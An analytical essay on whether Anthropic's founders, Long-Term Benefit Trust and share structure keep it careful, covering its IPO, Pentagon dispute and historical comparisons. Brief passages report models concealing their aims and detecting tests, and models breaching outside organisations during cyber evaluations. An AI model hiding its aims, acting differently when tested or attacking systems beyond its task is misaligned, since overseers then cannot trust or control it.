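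The money from the listing would help Anthropic survive a pause. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a private placement with suppliers raised roughly $105 billion more. That is over three times the computing payments due in the first year, so the company could survive a painful pause of several months, but not one lasting years.

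Anthropic has also been hiring so fast that a safety culture is hard to pass on. Financial Express reports that the company had about 5,300 employees in September, around 170% more than a year earlier, so more than six in ten must have joined during that year.

### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that listed in June, devoted 38 pages to them, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might become capable faster than it could develop safeguards.

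Some of the more specific warnings are more useful. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects it may become less able to measure whether its models act as intended, because they have got better at concealing their aims. The company also warns that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, since they increasingly do that research themselves, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

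Observers disagree about how frank the warnings are. Nolan calls them perhaps the wildest that any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because Nolan is comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what its own leaders say elsewhere. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which readers would not guess from a sentence saying that AI "could" pose existential risks.

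A long list of risks is weak evidence of a good safety culture, because shareholders can sue over dangers a company hid from them, which gives its lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of. The admissions about testing are stronger evidence because they make the product look worse. In the draft, Anthropic conceded that its models may detect when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes that passage and notes that Anthropic gave no figure for its spending on safety. The company had earlier said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. One week is a small sample, and the figure excludes staff costs, but 6% is a modest share for a company with Anthropic's stated purpose.

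Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a clear statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He writes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but thinks the rest of the slowdown Amodei called for in September has to cover the whole industry. Anthropic used the same reasoning for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and is now presenting it to investors. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic warned them that even its existing safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

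Ten days after Amodei's call, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that the slowdown was meant for future models that could fully automate AI research, for which present safeguards are inadequate, and not for today's models. That distinction is coherent, but Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's business plan centers on having its AI improve itself, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he has read the prospectus correctly, Anthropic is asking the industry to slow down on a technology that it has told investors it needs to compete.

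### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion. The Tech Portal calls the offering the largest initial public offering on record, although SpaceX's reached $85.7 billion after its banks sold their extra allotment of shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17.

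That day Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times also quotes him as saying that the listing had strengthened Anthropic's resolve by strengthening its finances.

Taken literally, Amodei's promise is stricter than Anthropic's written Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy makes an exception for a close race and he made none. But he did not say how much confidence would be enough or who would decide, and a company that wants to release a model can usually find reasons to be confident in it. If Anthropic meant to be bound by the promise, it could put the same words into the policy and drop the exception.

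The founders still hold a majority of the votes, so new shareholders cannot outvote them. The share price may affect ordinary employees more. The Tech Portal reports that employees who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. A safety researcher who recommends delaying a model could reduce the value of her own and her colleagues' savings. This was already true when Anthropic was private, but she can now look up the share price.

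### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The evaluations were meant to measure how well the models could attack computer systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

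The breaches count seriously against Anthropic. The company was founded to be careful, yet it set up dangerous tests incorrectly, and months passed between the first breach and the public disclosure. Anthropic disclosed the incidents itself, whereas Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI named its agents as the cause. But the timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment may have prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests, or at least to publish what it found.

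Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These steps delayed work the company wanted to do, but like OpenAI's pauses, they came after a public scandal, which makes them weaker evidence of a good safety culture. Both companies released new flagship models in September.

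Knowing what happened inside Anthropic between April and July would be more informative. If someone noticed the first breach and managers kept testing, the company ignored a warning. If nobody noticed, its monitoring was poor, which is probably easier to correct.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that AI companies were rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, Dagens PS reports. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%.

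Both men's posts attracted suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts shocked her but might partly be "PR and marketing". The State of AI, a website, pointed out that if Anthropic understated the danger in its prospectus, one of its senior safety researchers would be on record contradicting it.

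The suspicion does not fit Coxon well. According to NDTV, he gave up money by leaving before his shares had vested, and he criticised the industry when his employer was about to sell shares to investors. But his warning, as reported, was more about the race between companies than about any decision at Anthropic. He is a credible witness that the race frightens people who work on it, though he has not shown that Anthropic overruled its safety staff or rushed a particular release.

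Hubinger's case is slightly encouraging, because dissent is safer at a company where a senior researcher can publicly agree with someone who has just resigned in protest. However, OpenAI had also tolerated Mikita Balesni's public warnings before it dismissed him, by his account over his contacts with outsiders. Companies accept general warnings about AI much more readily than they accept an employee telling outsiders about a particular fault.

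### The dispute with the Pentagon

The strongest evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep its principles is its dispute with the American military. Claude was already running on classified systems when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, asked Anthropic in February 2026 to drop certain limits from its terms. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

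In March the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the government stop its staff and contractors from using Claude. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business as a result, according to Adevărul's Romanian report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed the figure. Even a loss of two or three billion dollars would be large for a company that took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year.

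The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue twice. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the government had issued it "to make a public example" of Anthropic, in violation of the company's right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as reported in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

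Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the appeals court's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the law required the government to show malice. The majority disagreed, finding it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

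Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the court had upheld remained in force.

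The day after the listing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said on television that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two limits Anthropic emphasises. He has a point that an army cannot easily rely on software whose maker decides what it may be used for. That would justify buying from another supplier, but it does not by itself justify telling contractors what they may use.

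Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of costly restraint because the government was a paying customer and giving in would have been easy. A company run purely by financial targets would probably have accepted the government's terms, especially before a share sale. The refusal may have impressed other customers and recruits, which would have offset some of the cost. Anthropic does not oppose all military work. According to Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon used Claude to support its operations in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

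The dispute was about what customers may do with Claude, though, not how fast Anthropic builds the next model. In the month it defied the Pentagon, Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause even when competitors were close. The two decisions are consistent if the company is willing to lose a customer over its principles but not to fall behind its competitors.

### Safety as a product

Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, and KSAT describes AI's combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. Critics have long called this "safety theater". Amodei answered in a 2025 CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that people can already verify some of what he says and that the rest depends on the future. The incentive matters more here than his sincerity.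 As long as customers pay extra for a careful supplier, caution is profitable, so Anthropic's caution doesn't show how it would behave if caution lost money.

Dagens PS reports that Anthropic told investors it expects the market to reward safe and trustworthy AI. The market will probably do so only for hazards that customers notice. Beyond the Pentagon dispute, there is some evidence that Anthropic also acts on other hazards. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. This reduced its sales and protected people who were not its customers, although releasing a powerful hacking tool to everyone would also have been a commercial risk.

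Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. She asked in an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News whether companies would rethink their guardrails, the limits on what their models will do, as they face Chinese models that answer almost anything. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, who said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

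The kind of competition Kreps describes has already begun. TechCentral.ie reports that in August 2026 open models, which anyone can download and modify, processed more than half of the text handled by Vercel, a platform for software developers, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Its customers were evidently willing to pay more for Claude, but Vercel's figures do not show how much of the premium was for safety and how much was for better code.

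## Do founders who worry about risk keep their companies careful?

Founders who worry about risk can make a company more careful, especially while it is small or when they are willing to take a loss. They are much less able to protect it from pressure to keep up with rivals, because a founder who fears what a rival might build has a reason to go faster. Earlier founders tried to protect their principles at DeepMind, Google and Ben & Jerry's, with mostly discouraging results.

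### How a founder's concern could help

Founders choose the first employees, who then choose many of the next. Interconnects observes that a company's employees mirror its leaders, often without realising it. If the founders take a worrying test result seriously, staff learn that reporting one is part of the job. The engineers who served as Boeing's chief executives did not keep the company careful, but unlike founders, who create a company's culture, they had inherited it.

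Founders can also give up revenue for a principle with less risk to their jobs. A board may quickly fire a hired chief executive who turns away billions in revenue. The founders' job security may partly explain Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use.

Founders who warn publicly about risk have a harder time acting against their warnings, because staff and critics can quote the warnings back to them. Dario Amodei (2026) describes a milder version of this pressure in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice soon afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He gives no figures, and this pressure can only work for practices that recruits notice and like.

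### What became of founders' models in Silicon Valley

The best research on founders' influence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began studying young technology companies in Silicon Valley in the mid-1990s. Its researchers asked founders what model of organisation they first had in mind, and asked current chief executives a similar question. They then compared the answers on what should bind employees to the company, how it should select them and how it should control their work.

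Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that the founder's model had survived unchanged in 57% of the companies that a founder still led, but in only 23% of the others. A founder's presence seems to help a model survive. But these companies were typically only about six years old, and 43% of those still led by a founder had already changed the model in some way. Part of the link may also arise because companies in trouble replace both their founder and their model.

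Staff turnover was higher at companies whose model had changed, and the people leaving seemed to be mostly the longest-serving. The average company lost about 13% of its staff a year. Baron and colleagues calculate that 43% of an original group would remain after six years at that rate, but only 16% at twice that rate. A company that unsettles its early employees can therefore lose most of them within a few years.

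Changing the model seemed to drive away the most staff when the first chief executive was still in charge, but this result was statistically weak. Baron and colleagues suggest that founders make unwritten bargains with their employees, and that a founder who breaks one and stays constantly reminds them of it. If they are right, Anthropic took an extra risk of losing staff when the same people who had promised to pause withdrew the promise.

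Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, followed the companies until June 2001. Of the 154 they could analyse, 28 failed. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure. Hiring a chief executive from outside had no appreciable effect on that risk, though it slowed the growth of the company's market value. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's (2007) summary of the research, the outcome depended on whether the original model survived the change of leader.

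None of the 11 companies that began with what the researchers call the commitment model failed. Their founders hired for cultural fit, wanted staff to feel they belonged and relied on colleagues to keep one another in line. AI developers that recruit people for their belief in the mission do something similar. However, with so few companies, the result could be luck. If each had faced the sample's average 18% risk of failure, all 11 would still have survived about one time in nine.

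These studies are good evidence that founders shape companies and that the effect can outlast them. But they measured how companies treated employees, so they are not direct evidence about caution, and a reckless founder's habits could last just as long. Hiring for shared beliefs can also make a company less safe, since people who agree with the founders may be slow to see their mistakes. Sarah Kreps of Cornell, quoted by Boston 25 News, describes Silicon Valley as an echo chamber whose members really think they are working for the good of humanity and might not ask the right questions about it.

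### Why a worried founder may still hurry

Founders leave, as most of OpenAI's did. Some start again elsewhere, but Interconnects doubts that researchers can keep doing this, because each new company takes longer to catch up. Starting again may also change little. Anthropic said repeatedly at its founding that it did not want to feed an arms race, but by the autumn of 2024 many people thought it had the strongest publicly available model.

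Anthropic's leaders had an argument for this, and it is a particularly dangerous one for a sincere founder to accept. If a rival is more careless, getting ahead of it can seem responsible, even if that means taking more risk oneself. The invented figures below show how the argument works. In each row, one of two companies builds a very powerful AI first, and the risk is the chance that this ends in disaster.

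| | Chance the careful company is first | Risk if it is | Risk if the rival is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | 50% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Only the careful company hurries | 80% | 13% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Both hurry | 50% | 13% | 23% | 18% |

The careful company lowers the overall risk by hurrying, as long as the rival does not respond. If the rival speeds up too, everyone is worse off than at the start. The argument also depends on the rival being more careless. If the rival's risk were also 10%, the careful company would raise the overall risk from 10% to 12.4% by hurrying, even if the rival did not respond. Founders have to estimate how careless their rivals are, and they have a strong incentive to overestimate it.

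Outsiders struggle to tell conviction from marketing in founders' warnings about AI. In January 2026 Amodei published a 38-page essay warning of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz wrote that it also read as a "positioning statement". A warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises its power. Interconnects treats the belief behind such warnings as real but notes that it helps AI companies tell compelling stories about themselves.

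Amodei is probably sincere about AI's risks, since he was working on them by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. But his sincerity is less reassuring than his admirers think. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the head of the company that is winning the race. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

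### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted safeguards before they would sell. Google agreed to set up an ethics board and to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use.

Google never named the members of the ethics board, which reportedly met only once, in 2015. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make DeepMind more independent, such as the kind nonprofits use. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. Two years later, after the success of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

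DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse, but they settled for a board whose powers were never made public. After the sale, they needed Google's money and computers. A defender of Hassabis could argue that he gave up independence for influence over all of Google's AI work, which may have done more for safety than a small independent laboratory could have.

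Google's pledge on weapons makes that defence harder. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained the decision in a blog post, writing that there was now global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

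Hassabis had once made a ban on military use a condition of selling his company, but he now justified ending a similar ban by pointing to rivals. No new owner or hostile shareholder had replaced him. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, since Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and Google said it would continue to respect international law and human rights.

### Google's founders

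Larry Page and Sergey Brin's Google is the best test of whether founders' control is enough to keep a company careful. When Google went public in 2004, they kept stock with ten votes a share, and together they later held a majority of the votes. They told investors that Google was not a conventional company and did not intend to become one. As Boston 25 News points out, the prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force.

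The founders' control did once help Google give up a large market on principle. In 2010, after hackers in China broke into its systems, Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, had pushed for this. Google lost most of its position in the world's largest internet market as a result, and the decision would have been much harder for a chief executive who was afraid of shareholders.

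By 2018, however, Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, while Page and Brin still ran its parent company, Alphabet. Journalists exposed the project, employees protested, and Google abandoned it. As with Project Maven, employees did more than the founders to defend the founders' principle.

Google's advertising is a slower example. In 1998, as graduate students, Brin and Page wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Google then became the world's largest search engine funded by advertising. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. For most of the years between the paper and the ruling, the founders could outvote all other shareholders combined.

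Google's motto, "Don't be evil", is still at the end of its code of conduct. It has lasted partly because it is too vague to forbid anything in particular, while the much more specific pledge on weapons was dropped in less than seven years. Page and Brin could have stopped the pledge's removal, because they kept their shareholder votes when they gave up their management posts in 2019.

### Ben & Jerry's

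The founders of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream company known for its political campaigns, obtained much more than DeepMind's did. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, the contract created an independent board with authority over its social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board chose its own successors and could go to court to enforce the agreement. Unilever controlled the finances and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

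The arrangement worked for about twenty years with little open conflict. Then in 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, which kept selling ice cream in the settlements. Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever, and the two sides settled that December.

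In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, claiming that Unilever had stopped it from speaking publicly about the war in Gaza. It later also claimed that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, because of the brand's activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025 after 47 years and said that the independence Unilever had promised was gone.

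Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Ben & Jerry's and the dispute. Magnum soon limited members of Ben & Jerry's board to nine years, so the chair, Anuradha Mittal, could no longer serve. Magnum had already declared her unfit for the post after an audit of Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation, and she rejected the criticism. Ben Cohen, the other founder, campaigned for Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who shared its values.

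The contract gave Ben & Jerry's board real power, which it used in public and in court long after the founders had sold their shares. But Unilever could sell part of the business without the board's consent, and Magnum could change the rules on who sat on the board. The dispute over Israel was about political speech rather than safety, and it cost the owner little compared with what a delayed model could cost an AI developer.

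### What four leaders have said and promised

Four men who lead frontier AI developers have warned for years that AI could be catastrophic. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March of that year, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and he registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month.

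Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, was a chance for all four to turn such warnings into commitments. Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could be an early sign of something much worse. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet. He saw little value in the 2023 proposal to pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. But he wrote that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

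He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second requires rivals to agree, and some forms of it also need the government's help because the law makes them hard for competitors to arrange. The third depends only on governments.

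Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the essay within days. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* includes a qualification from Musk that most coverage of his support omits.

| | What he said about the essay | What he promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
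| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI companies "must slow the pace" | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Altman (OpenAI) | "We need to pace the frontier" | Admit embedded evaluators |
| Musk (xAI) | "Dario is right", but research itself is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public | Nothing reported |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | It points "towards the right path forward", with details to settle and a role for an industry standards body | Nothing reported |

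None of the four promised to delay training or releasing any model. Embedded evaluators are valuable, and Amodei rightly says that nobody could verify a slowdown without them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But an evaluator who checks whether a company follows its own rules cannot slow it down if those rules allow it to keep pace with its rivals, as Anthropic's have since February. OpenAI's arrangements with its assessors also turned out to be narrower than Altman had promised.

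The conditional steps soon met resistance. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If governments will not act, a founder can promise to join a collective slowdown without having to slow down. The promise may still be sincere, since a founder who believed that only joint action would help would make the same offer.

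In November Amodei went somewhat further and proposed a law with five elements, including "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wrote that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators and taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily, which it hoped to formalise over time. Asking for a law that would bind his own company is better evidence of conviction than another warning, though it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

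He also wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is the most demanding promise any of the four has made, and it depends entirely on what Anthropic's own leaders believe. They would have to conclude that AI can't be built safely even though building it is their life's work, and do so under pressure from investors and a close competitor.

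### Giving away the money

Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit. These unusually large commitments partly address the suspicion that the founders are motivated by money.

Founders' pledges to give away most of their wealth remove less of the incentive to grow than they seem to. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Moran. Suppose a founder owned 1% of it, worth $20 billion, and had pledged to give away 80% of that stake. If delaying a model cut the share price by a tenth, the founder would personally lose $400 million and the causes they support would lose $1.6 billion. A selfish founder would mind the delay much less than without the pledge. One who cares about those causes would mind it as much as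 before, and could feel that growth had become a duty. The company's own fund has the same problem because it also holds shares.

Founders who plan to give away their wealth have a financial stake in the next release until they have sold their shares and donated the money.

The need for capital may be a greater danger than personal wealth. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it, as Interconnects recalls. Yet competition and the cost of computing were pushing OpenAI to become a commercial company. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving any tension in favour of their financial interests, despite their different legal forms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clear exception, but she is right that the need for capital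 pushes all three in that direction.

Moran reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic wanted to improve the whole industry, whether or not it was ahead of its rivals. But Amodei had admitted that same month that his Race to the Top works better for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. That advantage would give founders a reason to stay ahead even if they had given away all their shares.

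## Which legal structures could outlast the founders?

Founders retire, sell their shares or change their minds, so a promise that depends on them may not last. A legal structure can last longer if someone else has the power to enforce the company's purpose, learns in time when to use that power, and keeps it afterward. The structures at OpenAI and Anthropic protect each company's purpose fairly well from outside investors. They protect it less well from founders and chief executives, and they have little effect on ordinary engineering decisions.

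### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. Few decisions to release a model would breach this duty, because directors meet it with any informed decision that is free of conflicts of interest and that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve.

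The people the company affects cannot sue to enforce this duty. Only shareholders can, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Going public therefore made Anthropic much easier to sue. The 2% threshold that applied when it was private would be $40 billion at its present value of about $2 trillion. At the first day's closing price, $2 million bought about 20,600 shares, and many employees may own that many. But a shareholder who sued to make Anthropic slow down would be acting against her own financial interest.

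Public benefit corporation status protects directors who want to resist an investor, but it doesn't compel other directors to do so. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this protection with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him a bad owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interests too.

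A company can also rewrite the benefit it promises. Anthropic's first charter, from 2021, listed "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and Willison (2026) notes that every later version up to 2024 used different wording. The current charter refers to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is arguably better, but the company could use the same procedure to adopt worse wording.

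Dropping public benefit corporation status has become easier. Delaware used to require approval from two-thirds of the shares. Since 2020, it has required only a board resolution and a simple majority of the votes, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how little the status can mean when one person is in control. Musk registered it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent. By May 2024 it had given up the status, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. The public found out only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the state's records. None of this shows that xAI became less careful with its models. It does show that a company can end its legal commitment to the public without the public noticing.

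### Anthropic's trust

Almost nobody can force directors to put the public first, so who chooses them matters a great deal. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as the company's main innovation on the basic legal form.

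The trust owns a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove directors but pays nothing and cannot be sold. The trust is meant to have five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so on paper neither the founders nor the investors can pick them.

Anthropic says the trust elects a majority of its board, but this is only partly true. Ortutay reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The trust will therefore probably need the founders' approval for its fourth director.

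The listing appears to have weakened the trust here. Under the previous charter, the trust elected four directors and needed no such consent, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous writer who had read the charter. One of the four seats was vacant, and the chief executive could break a tie. If the new charter has kept the tie-break rule, an empty seventh seat would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote.

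The founders have a place on the nominating committee because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but not at a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the committee. The trust's power over the board has thus let a founder help decide who fills the trust's most important seat.

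NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, or replace directors who refused. Gadinis notes that trustees who disagree with the board "may not be able to remove a majority" of its directors.

The trustees' access to information is another weak point. Anthropic says the trust advises the board and company leaders as well as selecting directors. When it set up the trust in 2023, it also promised to notify the trustees of certain actions that would significantly change the business. But the trustees have other jobs and presumably learn most of what they know about the company from the managers they are meant to check. Boeing's directors also relied on managers for information, and one director assumed that safety was a given.

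### The founders' share

Anthropic's seven co-founders are the members of a company called Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the Class A shares, which the public can buy, together carry the other 49.9%. The founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

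Each of Anthropic's seven founders also holds about 1.6% of the total vote through their own shares, according to Financial Express, which makes 11.2% for all seven. If every other shareholder supported a proposal for a yearly outside audit of the company's safety work, it would have 38.7% of the vote.

| How the founders split | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven oppose it | 38.7% | 61.3% | Fails |
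| Four oppose it, three support it | 43.5% | 56.5% | Fails |
| Three oppose it, four support it | 95.2% | 4.8% | Passes |

Four people who own about 13% of the Class A shares can outvote all other shareholders combined. When one founder changes sides, support rises from 43.5% to 95.2%.

With 50.1% of the votes, the founders could also outvote investors who wanted Anthropic to test its models less, and the company justifies the arrangement on those grounds. Its draft prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, citing CNBC, reports that the founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own and that issuing more shares will not dilute those votes.

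The Straits Times adds that Anthropic has spread power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrated it in Musk. That is an improvement, since one founder cannot act alone. But the seven left OpenAI together and two of them are siblings, so they may well make the same mistakes. The Class F share also offers no protection if the founders decide that the company must keep up with a careless rival.

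### When the founders leave

The founders' control will not last forever. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* cites a September 2026 report by The Information that they would keep their 50.1% of the votes as long as three of the seven held a minimum number of shares. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If the final terms match both reports, control could become more concentrated before it ends, because a majority would shrink from four of seven founders to two of three. Those two people could then direct just over half the votes in the company.

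Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors the founders used to choose. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought most of the shares would need several annual meetings to replace all the directors that shareholders elect, and could not replace those elected by the trust.

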